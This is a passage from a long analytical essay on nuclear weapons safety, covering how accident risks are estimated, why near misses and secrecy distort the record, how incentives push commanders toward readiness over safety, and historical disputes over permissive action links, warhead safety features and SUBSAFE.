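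The problem is worse for rarer situations. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War"*, needed to estimate the probability that leaders would launch if a false warning reached them in a calm period. They found one suitable case. In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket looked like a submarine-launched missile to Russian radar operators, and Boris Yeltsin prepared for retaliation but didn't launch. One case without a launch gives an average probability of one in three. They found no cases during a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one in two. Both figures mostly reflect the starting assumption, so they are placeholders rather than findings about how presidents behave.

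All of this also assumes a constant rate, but the rate has changed. In the 1960s American bombers flew around the clock with nuclear weapons on board, and they no longer do. New equipment also brings its own problems. For example, false alarms are more common early in a warning system's life (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016). The eighty-year record combines those of several different forces, so a country that has just replaced its command system has a much shorter record for its current system than it thinks.

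### How engineers get smaller numbers

Designers want the risk from a nuclear bomb to be far below a few percent a year, and they can't wait for history to confirm that it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that a bomb in a plane crash must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear explosion. To show this from crashes alone with 95 percent confidence, the Air Force would need about three million crashes without a nuclear explosion.

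Engineers instead break the problem into parts. They might put three safety devices between the crash and the explosion, any one of which is enough to prevent it. To show that one device fails in fewer than one crash in a hundred, they need about 300 simulated crashes without a failure. Nine hundred tests cover all three devices, and multiplying the failure rates (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01) gives a one-in-a-million chance that all three fail in the same crash. Component tests and analysis can therefore establish a failure rate too low for any service record to show.

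The multiplication is valid only if the devices fail independently. Suppose that one crash in a thousand causes a fire hot enough to defeat all three devices at once. The chance of an explosion is then at least one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the calculated figure, and the 900 separate tests might not reveal it. To find the problem, the engineers would have to think of the fire first and then test the devices together in it. According to Borrie's *A Limit to Safety*, a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, American weapon designers didn't understand some possible causes of an accidental explosion until at least the 1960s, when thousands of weapons were already in service.

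In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. On one of them, five of the six safety devices failed. If each device had failed in one crash out of ten, independently of the others, five or more would fail in the same bomb only about once in 18,000 crashes. The United States had far fewer such crashes than that. One case can't show why so many devices failed, and each may have been more likely to fail than one in ten. But it's also possible that the fall itself took the bomb through several of the steps of a normal bomb drop, so that one cause defeated several safeguards.

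The same method works for a whole warning system, with less certainty at each step. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a fault tree, which starts from a launch in response to a false warning and works back through everything that would have to go wrong. A sensor must report an attack, a second source must seem to confirm it, officers must take the matter to the president, and the president must decide to launch before anyone finds the mistake. They gave each step a range of probabilities and had a computer run through many random combinations. They warn that a complete analysis would need far more information than governments publish, and that nobody may be able to predict all the ways the parts of such a complex system interact.

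Their model's results can also depend heavily on one judgment, which is whether leaders might believe a false warning even when relations with Russia are calm. In the main version they might, but in an alternative version they never would, and the entire risk comes from periods of crisis. Both assumptions seem defensible, and no record of conferences can show which is right.

### What near misses add

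A near miss is evidence about some of the steps that lead to a disaster. Even without disasters to count, analysts can therefore estimate how often near misses happen and how often one would end in disaster, then multiply the two estimates. This method works only under certain conditions.

In a hypothetical 20-year period, 30 bombers carrying nuclear weapons crash, and none of the crashes causes a nuclear explosion. The crash rate is 1.5 a year, and the upper bound on the chance of an explosion per crash is 3/30, or 10 percent. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of 15 percent a year, or 3/20. An analyst would get the same bound by counting only the 20 years without an explosion, so counting the crashes, like counting missile-years, doesn't tighten it.

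To lower this bound, the analyst needs separate evidence about the remaining step, which is whether the last safety device works. If tests show that the device fails in fewer than one crash in a hundred, the bound drops from 15 percent to 1.5 percent a year. This calculation combines the failure rate from the tests with the near misses, which give a realistic estimate of how often safety depends on the last device.

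Accidents also show when a risk has changed, even if none has caused a nuclear explosion. In 1968 a bomber with four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the next day the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air. If crashes with nuclear weapons then became ten times rarer and the chance of an explosion per crash stayed the same, the overall risk of an explosion from a crash also fell tenfold, whatever that chance was.

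The warning system provides few cases for this method. In the 18 months Hart and Goldwater examined, four false or ambiguous warnings reached a threat assessment, and none went on to a missile attack conference. The 3/n rule is too crude for four trials, and the exact 95 percent upper bound is 53 percent. Half of all such warnings could therefore have reached the president, and the records don't show what he would have done. They contain plenty of information about the first stages of a false alarm, but those stages matter least.

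A crisis would change the odds at every step. According to Blair's account, which Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD gave about equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence when it judged a warning, and signs of attack from any two of them were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence might already point to an attack, so a single false alarm from a satellite would be enough. Officers might even count a failed sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs could have disabled it. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came in peacetime, when the officers who dismissed them had little other reason to expect a war. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, officers could have believed the same alarms.

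Near misses are also hard to learn from because people can read the same event as proof that the safeguards work or as a warning that they nearly failed. How people read it is a question about organizations more than statistics.

### Secrecy and under-reporting

The public record understates the number of near misses, because officials have strong reasons to hide a close call and few reasons to invent one. Bennett adds that the people who nearly caused an accident may never have realized it. He therefore treats the known cases as a lower bound.

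Some false alarms, or important details about them, became public only decades later. The public did not learn of the false warning of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published the memorandum about it in 2012. The radar alarm of October 1979 had long been on the senators' list, but the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) first revealed that it had led to a four o'clock call to the White House aide William Odom. Sources also disagree about the date of a famous case, in which Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, is said to have been a minute from telling the president that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. The National Security Archive dates that call to November 1979, while the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980.

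These are American cases, and the United States is unusually open. According to Chatham House, a policy institute in London, little is known about past accidents in most other nuclear-armed states. It also warns that harsh inspections and punishments can make people afraid to report mistakes and lead commanders to cover up incidents. Punishing every error may reduce reports without reducing errors. In 2014 the Air Force suspended 34 missile launch officers for cheating on proficiency tests. By 2011 the Defense Science Board was recommending fewer inspections of bomber and missile units, according to Kristensen in *Defense Science Board*.

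Secrecy distorts estimates based on near misses more than it distorts the count of disasters, since a nuclear explosion would be very hard to hide. If half of all near misses go unreported, an analyst who multiplies the reported rate by the chance that a near miss becomes a disaster will get half the true risk. Trends are also hard to interpret, because a rise in reported incidents may mean that weapons are less safe, or only that people have become more willing to report problems.

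Inspection grades have the same weakness. The Minot bomber wing was certified when it lost track of six warheads in 2007, and it failed its inspection in May 2008, after months of extra scrutiny. Air Force officials said inspections had become tougher since the incident, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The wing may well have been handling its weapons more carefully when it failed in 2008 than it had been in 2007, while certified.

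## Why do organizations act on the failures they can count?

A bomber wing can grow careless for years without its accident record changing, but launch crews who get worse usually start failing drills. This difference alone doesn't show that commanders will put readiness first, but researchers have given four reasons to expect it. Neglecting safety usually does no harm for a long time. Rewards draw effort towards whatever a superior can measure. People mistake lucky escapes for successes. Secrecy and fear of blame keep organizations from learning from their own accidents. Most of the evidence comes from NASA, industry and experiments. Only the argument about secrecy and blame comes from a study of nuclear weapons.

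### Why dropping a check looks free

"Safety is a term defined more by its absence than its presence," the psychologist James Reason wrote in *In Search of Safety*. Managers like to judge safety by accidents and injuries because these are easy to count. But Reason argued that once accidents become rare, managers learn very little from the count. Two organizations with equally clean records can differ greatly in how well they would withstand a mishap, and neither may know it. He illustrates this with an egg and a bowl on a tray. While the tray is level, the egg stays whole whether it sits in the bowl or balances on top of the upturned bowl. But a slight tilt will break the balanced egg, whereas an egg in the bowl will survive a good deal of tilting.

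Marais (2005) argues in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* that safety and performance seem to conflict because people see their results over different periods. A manager who drops a safety check saves time and money that week, and can say how much. The benefit of keeping the check would be an accident that doesn't happen, perhaps years later. Many of her examples come from NASA, where delays had obvious consequences. When the agency missed the launch date for one shuttle mission, it lost the chance to study Halley's comet for at least 76 years. Before the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA employees had a screensaver that counted down to a construction milestone for the space station.

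In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and her supervisor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Nancy Leveson, describe how this can turn into complacency. An organization starts with many accidents, so managers and regulators watch it closely. Accidents become rarer, until people stop believing that one could happen. Close oversight then looks harsh and expensive, and when budgets are tight, managers cut training and inspections. The risk rises, but accidents usually don't follow at once, so the cuts seem to have done no harm and further cuts become easier to defend. When accidents do return, the cuts may have happened so long ago that investigators miss the connection.

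This can go on for a long time. Suppose a base starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident each year, and every year its managers drop one check, which doubles the risk. By the fifth year the risk is 32 in a thousand, but the base still has about a 94 percent chance of getting through all five years without an accident. If it does, its managers can point to five cuts that apparently did no harm. Now suppose they had cut launch training instead, and the share of drills that crews failed had doubled each year from one in a hundred. By the fifth year crews would be failing about one drill in three, and somebody would have noticed.

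Marais and Leveson's main case is again NASA. After a fire killed the crew of an Apollo spacecraft on the launch pad in 1967, the agency built one of the best safety programs of its day. Later it declared the space shuttle "operational", and several of its safety offices lost staff or duties because managers thought routine flights needed less checking. The commission that investigated the loss of Challenger in 1986 wrote of a "Silent Safety Program". NASA then reorganized its safety work, but Marais and Leveson found many of the same faults after the loss of Columbia.

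These histories show that the loop can happen, but they can't show how often it does, because the researchers picked organizations that had accidents. An organization that relaxed its checks and was lucky, or one that stayed strict for decades, would not be in the sample.

The loop usually continues until an accident stops it. Marais describes NASA as swinging between fear of accidents and fear of missed launches, with each disaster pushing it back towards caution. Nuclear forces have had only near misses, so their push towards caution is weaker. Four years after the flight from Minot, the Defense Science Board called for fewer inspections. That looks like an example of the loop, though it may still have been good advice.

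### Ten hours of crew time

Slow feedback could mislead even a commander who cares equally about readiness and safety. Rewards can lead him to neglect safety even when he knows he is doing so. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how an employer should pay someone who has two tasks when only one can be measured. One of its examples is teachers whose pay depends on test scores, who might then spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

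Their model also applies to a missile crew. Suppose the crew will work ten hours a week without any special reward and doesn't care how it divides them between launch drills, which evaluators score, and safety work, which nobody can score. Suppose also that the value of the crew's work is the number of drill hours multiplied by the number of safety hours. The commander asks for five hours of each, the crew has no reason to refuse, and the value is 5 × 5 = 25.

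Now he offers a bonus for good drill scores. An hour of either task is equally tiring, but only drills earn a bonus, so the crew spends all ten hours on drills. It may even work two extra hours to earn more. The value is now 12 × 0 = 0. A larger bonus would add drill hours but no safety work. He can't offer a matching bonus for safety because he can't measure it. His best choice is to reward neither task, even if the drill scores are perfectly accurate.

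Multiplying the hours rests on the strong assumption that no amount of readiness can make up for having no safety at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume the same about the unmeasured task in their example of a builder who renovates a house. The assumption is reasonable for a nuclear force with no safety at all, but a force doesn't become worthless because a crew skips one hour of safety work. If the two values were added instead, and a drill hour were worth three times as much as a safety hour, the commander would want all ten hours spent on drills and the bonus would do no harm.

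The model also assumes that the two tasks compete for the same effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom have a more general formula, and for a crew that doesn't mind an uncertain reward it comes to this:

best bonus per drill hour = value of a drill hour − (value of a safety hour × safety hours lost per extra drill hour)

If an hour of drill and an hour of safety work are each worth 1, the best bonus for drills depends on how much safety work each extra hour of drill displaces. The best bonus is zero if it displaces a full hour, as in the example, 0.5 if it displaces half an hour, and 1 if it displaces nothing. If an hour of drill instead led the crew to do half an hour more safety work, the best bonus would be 1.5, because rewarding drills would then increase safety work too. Drills that reward only speed probably wouldn't have this effect, but drills in which the crew really has to compare authentication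 codes might, because they practice both obeying valid orders and rejecting invalid ones.

Armed forces don't pay crews by the drill, but grades can affect promotions, and the model's reasoning applies to any reward. The model also suggests that an employer can get around the problem by giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, or by restricting what workers may do instead of rewarding what they do well. Holmstrom and Milgrom write, "Constraints are substitutes for performance incentives." The two-person rule and the flat prohibitions in the nuclear surety standards are such constraints. The lack of a safety bonus therefore isn't evidence that a nuclear force neglects safety, since the force may have recognized that safety needs rules.

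The economists' own evidence comes from the electronics industry, where companies tended to employ salespeople directly, rather than use independent agents, when they found it hard to measure what each person sold. This fits the model, but selling electronics is very different from running a missile base.

### When the score stops working

A worker with a strong reason to score well can also get the score by cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her students answers to the state's tests in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. The 34 missile launch officers whom the Air Force suspended in 2014 had cheated on proficiency tests, and an officer whose career depends on high scores has much the same motive as the teacher.

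Suppose that 100 officers take a test that 85 of them could pass honestly. If the answers go around, all 100 pass. A year later training has got worse, and only 70 could pass honestly, but all 100 pass again. The score no longer changes when the officers' knowledge does, so a commander who relies on it will see a decline in readiness no sooner than a decline in safety. (The number of suspensions doesn't show how much knowledge the force had really lost. Some officers may have known enough to pass and cheated to get a perfect score.)

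Rewarding people for a good safety record can have the same result. Marais and Leveson describe schemes that reward the workers who report the fewest incidents, which gives workers a reason to keep quiet about small accidents and near misses. The workplace then seems to become safer while managers know less about it. Marais and Leveson cite a study of the California construction industry that found such a scheme could make safety worse.

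### Lucky escapes

A near miss should correct some of these errors, because it reveals a weakness before a disaster. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people see near misses as signs of weakness. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded in one version of the story, failed in another, and succeeded only because of luck in a third.

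The participants rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and clearly differently from the one whose mission failed. If only luck separates a near miss from a failure, those two managers deserve similar ratings. An organization that judges its managers this way will promote some people for being lucky.

Dillon and Tinsley then studied what people do after a near miss. In one experiment, everyone read the same data about failures, but only one group read a final paragraph about near misses, according to the paper's online supplement. Across their studies, people who knew about the near misses chose a riskier option more often.

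That choice could be sensible, since a mission that doesn't fail is some evidence that the risk is low. But whether people should raise or lower their estimate of the risk can depend on what they record about the mission. Suppose a spacecraft design is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound design fails on 1 percent of missions and has a near miss on another 4 percent, while a flawed one fails on 20 percent and has a near miss on another 30 percent. Before the first flight, the chance of failure is 10.5 percent. The first flight then ends in a near miss. An engineer who records only that it didn't fail should lower her estimate for the next flight to about 9.5 percent, because flawed designs fail more often. If she records the near miss, she should raise her estimate to nearly 18 percent, because near misses are much more common with flawed designs.

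Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were updating their estimates in this way, and concluded that most of the effect had another cause. People felt safer after a near miss without necessarily believing that failure had become less likely. If so, giving managers a better probability figure may not help much, because they could accept the figure and still feel safe. In a later article, Tinsley acknowledged that bad leadership sometimes keeps organizations from learning from near misses, but also pointed to more basic psychological causes.

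Nobody in these experiments was handling a nuclear weapon, but the NASA participants knew about dangerous technology and judged the lucky manager much as the students did.

### Fear, blame and secrecy

Even people who recognize a near miss may not be able to learn from it. Sagan searched formerly classified archives on American nuclear weapons and found a history of close calls. He had begun fairly hopeful about how organizations learn from trial and error, but he came to think that politics inside and around an organization hinders that learning.

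The cause of an accident is often unclear, which leaves room for a convenient explanation. After the false alarm of November 1979, NORAD could never reproduce the exact failure. In such a case a commander can blame a technician, a contractor can blame the commander, and the evidence may not settle who is right. *Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety* (Reiman and Rollenhagen, 2011) points out that investigators who look for human error in hindsight always find some, which makes it easy to blame the person nearest to the accident. Reason (1997) calls one familiar response "blame and train". It lets an organization be seen to act and calms people's fears, but the system may be no safer.

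People who expect blame also report less. Marais and Leveson note that when the Federal Aviation Administration promised not to prosecute pilots who reported near-collisions, reports tripled. When it withdrew the promise, they fell to a sixth of that level, which, taken at face value, is half as many as before the promise. The number of actual near-collisions can hardly have risen and fallen this much, so most of the change must have been in pilots' willingness to report them.

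Secrecy then keeps lessons from spreading. Chatham House argues that nuclear-armed states hinder both accountability and learning by hiding past incidents. A crew can't learn from another base's mistake if it never hears about it. Outsiders also have difficulty challenging a convenient explanation, because the documents that might disprove it are classified.

Fear of blame does more damage to safety records than to readiness records, because safety records depend much more on people reporting themselves. A crew has reason to hide a failed launch drill as well as a skipped safety check, but evaluators see the failed drill for themselves, while often the only witnesses to the skipped check are the people who skipped it.

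Organizations do sometimes learn. After the Minot flight, the Air Force changed its handling rules and, among other things, put placards on nuclear weapons in storage, which should help prevent the same mix-up. But Marais and Leveson warn that a fix aimed at one accident can take away the pressure to look for deeper causes. One of the deeper causes at Minot was that several groups of people had stopped checking, and placards don't help unless people look at them.

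### The reply from high-reliability theory

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others have a more optimistic theory, which holds that some organizations run dangerous technology for long periods with very few serious failures because they work at it. The overview *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists these organizations' methods, which include leadership that puts safety first, constant training, several independent channels for decisions, and authority for the people closest to a problem. The methods that bear most on rare accidents are learning from near misses and imagining failures that haven't happened yet. An organization like this treats a small fault as a warning about a large one, so it has something to act on even in years without an accident.

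Some of this advice doesn't suit nuclear forces. Nobody wants a missile crew to have the authority to start a launch, though it can have the authority to stop one. Backups can also hide mistakes. Marais and Leveson describe an Air Force system with two relief valves, where the operator was supposed to open the second if the first stuck. The first valve did stick, but its indicator lights showed it as open because the circuit registered only that power had reached the valve. The operator left the second valve shut, and there was an explosion. The engineers had been so confident in the backup that they hadn't examined the wiring.

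Sagan thought American nuclear weapons were a hard test for his pessimistic view. The military had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, so high reliability should have been possible there if it was possible anywhere. He still found close calls. A defender of the optimistic theory could reply that none of them ended in a nuclear explosion. Both sides can cite that record, so they need evidence other than disasters to settle the disagreement.

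The theories do disagree about what people do during long periods without accidents. If complacency is normal, they should inspect and train less, and reports of small faults should dwindle as people stop looking or become afraid to speak. A high-reliability organization should maintain or tighten its checks, and its people should keep reporting small faults. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) adds that encouraging more reports should make incidents less severe over time. A rise in reports is ambiguous by itself, so an investigator would also need to know how serious the incidents were and whether the same fault came back.

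Some evidence suggests that organizations can get better at this. Marcus and Nichols, in *On the Edge*, followed two nuclear power facilities over several years and found that how each distributed attention, knowledge and resources affected whether people recognized potential problems. Design World reported on a study of problems on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, which found that people recognized more near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the importance of the project. Commanders therefore have some influence over whether people read a lucky escape as a success.

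The finding about important projects may not apply as well to launch crews. They already know that nuclear weapons matter, and a commander who stresses the mission's importance may only make them keener to be ready. His crews would need to hear that stopping a doubtful launch is also part of the mission, and to see that an officer who reports his own mistake can still get promoted.

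## Has readiness beaten safety in past nuclear decisions?

Commanders may have reasons to put readiness first without acting on them, so the claim needs testing against actual decisions. Blair (2014), the former launch officer, reviewed a history of American nuclear accidents by the journalist Eric Schlosser and concluded that the perceived need for usable weapons "overrode concerns for their safety". Several disputes over locks and warheads support his conclusion. In other cases safety took priority, once within a day. Most of the evidence comes from critics and from files the government released under pressure, so the public record probably leaves out some safeguards the services accepted without objection.

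### Locks for Europe but not for Minuteman

In December 1960 fifteen members of Congress toured NATO bases to check how the United States looked after its roughly 3,000 nuclear weapons in Europe. Foreign soldiers routinely guarded, moved and handled the weapons. German pilots sat in German planes loaded with American bombs, and one American sentry with a rifle was there to stop them from taking off, according to an article by Schlosser reprinted in Common Dreams (2014). Launching missiles in Italy supposedly required two people, including an American with a key. Congressman Chet Holifield told a closed session that an Italian could get the key by hitting the American with a blackjack, according to the National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013). The congressional committee also asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession"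 of the bombs on allied aircraft, according to OpEdNews (2020).

The lawmakers found the danger by investigating, not because anyone had stolen a bomb or fired one without permission. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the American armed services, saw no need for any changes. They argued that nobody could expect a single device to increase both safety and readiness. They also considered the weapons in Europe adequately safe within the limits of operational requirements, a standard that put readiness ahead of safety.

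On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links for NATO's nuclear weapons, and by the mid-1960s most of the weapons had one. Officials had first called the devices "prescribed action links" but chose a name that sounded less restrictive, hoping to appease the military. Commanders also had a reason to want the locks, which let them scatter their weapons in a crisis, making them harder to destroy, without losing control of them. But when two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought in 1974, the secretary of defense learned that many short-range weapons still had no lock. Fitting the rest took another two years.

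Kennedy's order didn't cover weapons that only Americans held, and the Air Force and the Navy blocked coded switches on those weapons for years. In the August 1963 memorandum *Permissive link for Minuteman*, US Department of Defense officials put off a decision on locking the main land-based missile until they had considered a report on whether a lock was feasible. Schlosser dates the switches on American missiles and bombers to the early 1970s, and the Air Force took them as an insult to its people.

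The services had two practical objections to the locks. A code from Washington might not arrive in a war, and a saboteur who understood the locks might be able to "dud" every Minuteman missile at once. These worries were serious because a lost code would stop many missiles together, so buying more wouldn't help.

But a drill score overstates the harm a lock does, because every drill begins with a launch order and the score leaves out the chance of a real one. Suppose drills show that a lock would make 2 percent of valid launch orders fail, and suppose the chance of a real launch order is 1 percent a year. The lock would then cause a failed launch about once in 5,000 years, since 0.02 × 0.01 is 0.0002. If a failed launch and an unauthorized launch were equally bad, the lock would be worth having as long as it prevented more than one unauthorized launch every 5,000 years, on average. A commander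 sees the 2 percent, but he can't measure the chance of war or of an unauthorized launch.

This comparison leaves out deterrence. If an enemy learned that the locks often failed, war might become more likely, and the expected harm from the locks would rise.

### Eight zeros

Strategic Air Command may have made the locks useless. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, wrote that when he was a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, the unlock code was 00000000 and every crew knew it. The launch checklist even had crews confirm that nobody had dialed in any other digit. According to Blair, the command worried far less about unauthorized launches than about the locks interfering with a wartime order. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense for most of the 1960s, believed he had personally seen to the locks. When Blair told him about the zeros, he said he was "shocked, absolutely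 shocked and outraged".

The Pentagon has denied the story, telling the House Armed Services Committee that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Commonplace Facts (2020) reports that the Pentagon's response also described a launch as having two separate steps. A crew must enable the missile, and two launch control centers must then command it to launch, using codes they don't store.

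In a 2015 reply, Blair compared old launch manuals. In the 1973 edition, the eight thumbwheels on the enable panel normally stood at 00000000. To unlock the missiles, a crew member turned a switch 45 degrees, and the checklist had no step for entering a code. The March 1978 edition required crews to dial in a code that came with the launch order. Blair complained that the Air Force described this procedure to Congress without mentioning that it began only in 1977.

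The two accounts may be compatible. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to another panel. The zeros could have been the resting position of the wheels, with the working code stored in the equipment behind them. The Air Force's denial would then be literally true, but the code's digits matter less than where it was kept. According to Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977, which Blair quotes, the change was meant to end each control center's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from the center. So before 1977 the code was already there. Two people still had to turn their keys, but they needed nothing from Washington to unlock the missiles.

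Minuteman missiles got real outside codes fifteen years after Kennedy's order for Europe. After leaving the Air Force in 1974, Blair had pressed it to consider what terrorists could do in a launch center, and he co-authored an article on the subject in 1977. But his later account suggests that the lock became acceptable because it saved crew time. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, to save money. Fewer crews meant more frequent shifts, so the command decided to let one officer sleep while the other stayed awake. (Crews had been sleeping on duty all along, against the two-person rule, and the Air Force had ignored it.) With one officer asleep, the rule no longer protected the launch panel, and a lock with an outside code could take its place.

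McNamara's surprise suggests that whether a safety failure is visible depends partly on who is looking. Thousands of launch officers could see the zeros on the panel, but the secretary of defense couldn't see them from the Pentagon, and apparently nobody told him. Unlike an unauthorized launch, a disabled lock is easy for an outsider to find if they have the right to inspect the room.

### Safer parts for old warheads

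Locks are meant to stop people, so to prevent accidents, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories worked on keeping stray electricity away from a warhead's detonators. In the modern design, the parts that fire the warhead sit in a sealed region, and power can get in only through two switches called strong links. One closes when it receives a specific coded signal from the operator, and the other when it senses the motion of a normal flight. Each link should close by mistake in fewer than one accident in a thousand. Because the links are independent, both should close by mistake in fewer than one accident in a million, which meets the American design goal.

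The warhead also has weak links, which are parts designed to fail early. For example, a capacitor melts at a fairly low temperature, so a fire should make the warhead inoperable before the heat can damage the strong links. If a bomb falls out of a disintegrating plane, as at Goldsboro in 1961, the fall might resemble a normal flight, but it is very unlikely to produce the operator's signal.

In the 1970s, Sandia's scientists wanted to add more safety measures to existing warheads. Borrie reports that the Air Force resisted because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons. New weapons offered gains the Air Force could show Congress, such as range or accuracy. The old warheads had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion, so refitting them couldn't improve their record.

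The argument was still going on in May 1990, when the directors of the national laboratories told Congress that the warhead of the Short-Range Attack Missile was unsafe and that the missile should be taken off the bombers kept ready for immediate takeoff. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), a nuclear explosion was very unlikely, though scientists wouldn't rule one out. The greater danger was that a burning or dropped warhead would spread radioactive dust. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missiles off those bombers the following month. The Cold War was ending, which made the loss of readiness easier to accept, but the testimony probably explains why he acted in June.

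A public accident doesn't always bring such a quick decision. The United States kept its aging Titan II missiles longer than was safe, Borrie writes, because it hoped to trade them away in arms talks with the Soviet Union. The missiles ran on hazardous liquid fuel. In September 1980 a technician in Arkansas dropped a tool in a silo, and it pierced a missile. The fuel leaked and the missile later exploded, though its warhead did not detonate. The Air Force began retiring the Titans two years later and finished in 1987.

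The Navy chose ordinary high explosive over insensitive high explosive for the W88, a warhead for its Trident II missile. Insensitive high explosive is much harder for a fire or a blow to set off, but it releases less energy for its weight, so it makes a warhead bigger and heavier. A missile with heavier warheads either flies less far or carries fewer of them. Engineers could calculate the lost range before anyone built the missile, while the benefit of the safer explosive was preventing an accident that probably wouldn't have happened anyway.

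Changing the explosive afterwards would have been difficult. The physicist Ray Kidder estimated that the United States would need 10 to 20 nuclear tests to put modern safety features into the warheads of Minuteman III and two Trident missiles. In October 1991, three senators asked him to reconsider his estimate and work out how many tests the country could avoid if the Navy did without insensitive explosive. According to *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, members of Congress had earlier asked Kidder whether past reliability problems showed that such tests were necessary at all. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. If tests were necessary, an untested redesigned warhead would be safer in a crash, but planners would have less reason to trust it in a war.

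### The safety device that disabled warheads

The military had good reason to be wary of safety devices. The W47, the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile, had a wire of boron and cadmium inside its nuclear core. If an accident set off the conventional explosive, the wire was supposed to absorb enough neutrons to stifle a chain reaction. A mechanism pulled the wire out to arm the warhead. But after time in storage, the wire tended to break as it came out, and a piece left behind could stifle the intended explosion too. For a while, much of the American missile submarine fleet carried defective warheads. Designers eventually changed the warhead.

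No launch drill could have revealed this fault, because a crew could receive its order, check the codes and fire a working missile with a dud warhead. But once technicians thought of testing the wires, they could find the fault quickly. If half the warheads had it, testing five would give a 97 percent chance of finding at least one bad wire (1 − 0.5⁵). The wire's safety benefit had no such quick test. Measuring it would have meant counting accidents in which the explosive went off and only the wire prevented a nuclear explosion.

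So a commander who remembered the W47 could oppose the next safety device by citing how many warheads had been ruined, while the device's supporters couldn't say how many explosions such devices had prevented. The W47 is the strongest reason to take the Joint Chiefs' worry seriously. But the fault was in one particular wire, and a better design fixed it, so the case doesn't show that every safety device reduces a weapon's reliability enough to matter.

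The W47 is also an example of a readiness failure that stayed hidden. Until the wires were tested, the Navy overestimated its readiness, and it had no more warning of this than it would have had of an accident.

### Crashes and a lost submarine

In the 1960s, the Air Force kept nuclear-armed B-52s in the air, ready to head straight for their targets if war broke out. The National Security Archive's *The Air Force versus Hollywood* calls this one of the service's most remarkable, if problematic, capabilities. The flights greatly improved readiness because bombers already in the air couldn't be destroyed on their runways.

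In January 1966 one of these bombers collided with a tanker aircraft over Spain, and four hydrogen bombs fell near Palomares. The ordinary explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over the countryside. The United States reduced the flights but kept some going. It did not stop putting nuclear weapons on them until a day after the crash near Thule in January 1968.

One of the Goldsboro bombs came closer to a nuclear explosion than the bombs in Spain or Greenland seem to have, but the flights continued for another seven years. The Goldsboro bombs fell inside the United States, while the accidents at Palomares and Thule left plutonium on the soil and ice of other countries, so Washington had to answer to foreign governments.

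Goldsboro might also have had less effect than the 1968 crash because the United States needed the flights much more in 1961. It had few long-range missiles then, but about 1,000 Minutemen by the late 1960s. The missiles can explain why the country was able to stop the flights in 1968, but not why it stopped them the day after a crash.

The US Navy responded even more thoroughly after USS Thresher sank during a deep dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Within months the Navy set up a program called SUBSAFE, which covers everything that keeps water out of a submarine or helps it surface after flooding. The Navy certifies a boat only if the managers who run the program, the engineers who are responsible for the technical standards, and a separate safety and quality office all agree. The managers answer for cost and schedule, but they can't waive a technical requirement on their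 own.

The Navy lost sixteen submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost only USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and did not have SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate, the chance of going sixty years without losing a certified boat would be about two in a billion. Better submarines must account for some of the improvement, and the fleet has changed in size. But this record is much stronger evidence than eighty years without an accidental nuclear launch, because submarines used to sink often enough for a drop in losses to be noticeable.

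*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), helps explain why an independent office might matter. They argue that when safety conflicts with other goals, people won't always put safety first unless some safeguard requires it. They doubt that organizations can rely on shared good intentions. Aircraft carriers have a good reputation for safety in peacetime, when a captain can cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. In a war, safety competes with speed and with the plans of people outside the ship.

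SUBSAFE is a weaker test of the conflict between readiness and safety than it may seem. A sunken submarine can't fire its missiles, so preventing its loss serves both readiness and safety. The program costs money and delays ships, but nobody could object that it might stop a valid launch order, which was the objection to coded locks.

### Leaders who fear their own officers

Some governments have put political control ahead of readiness without an accident prompting them. For years, Soviet leaders had separate custodial units keep most warheads away from the missiles and bombers. A rebellious commander would have had to get hold of the warheads before he could use them, but the arrangement would also have slowed a response to a surprise attack.

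When French generals in Algeria rebelled against President de Gaulle in the early 1960s, his government reportedly ordered the explosion of a nuclear device there so that the generals couldn't seize it.

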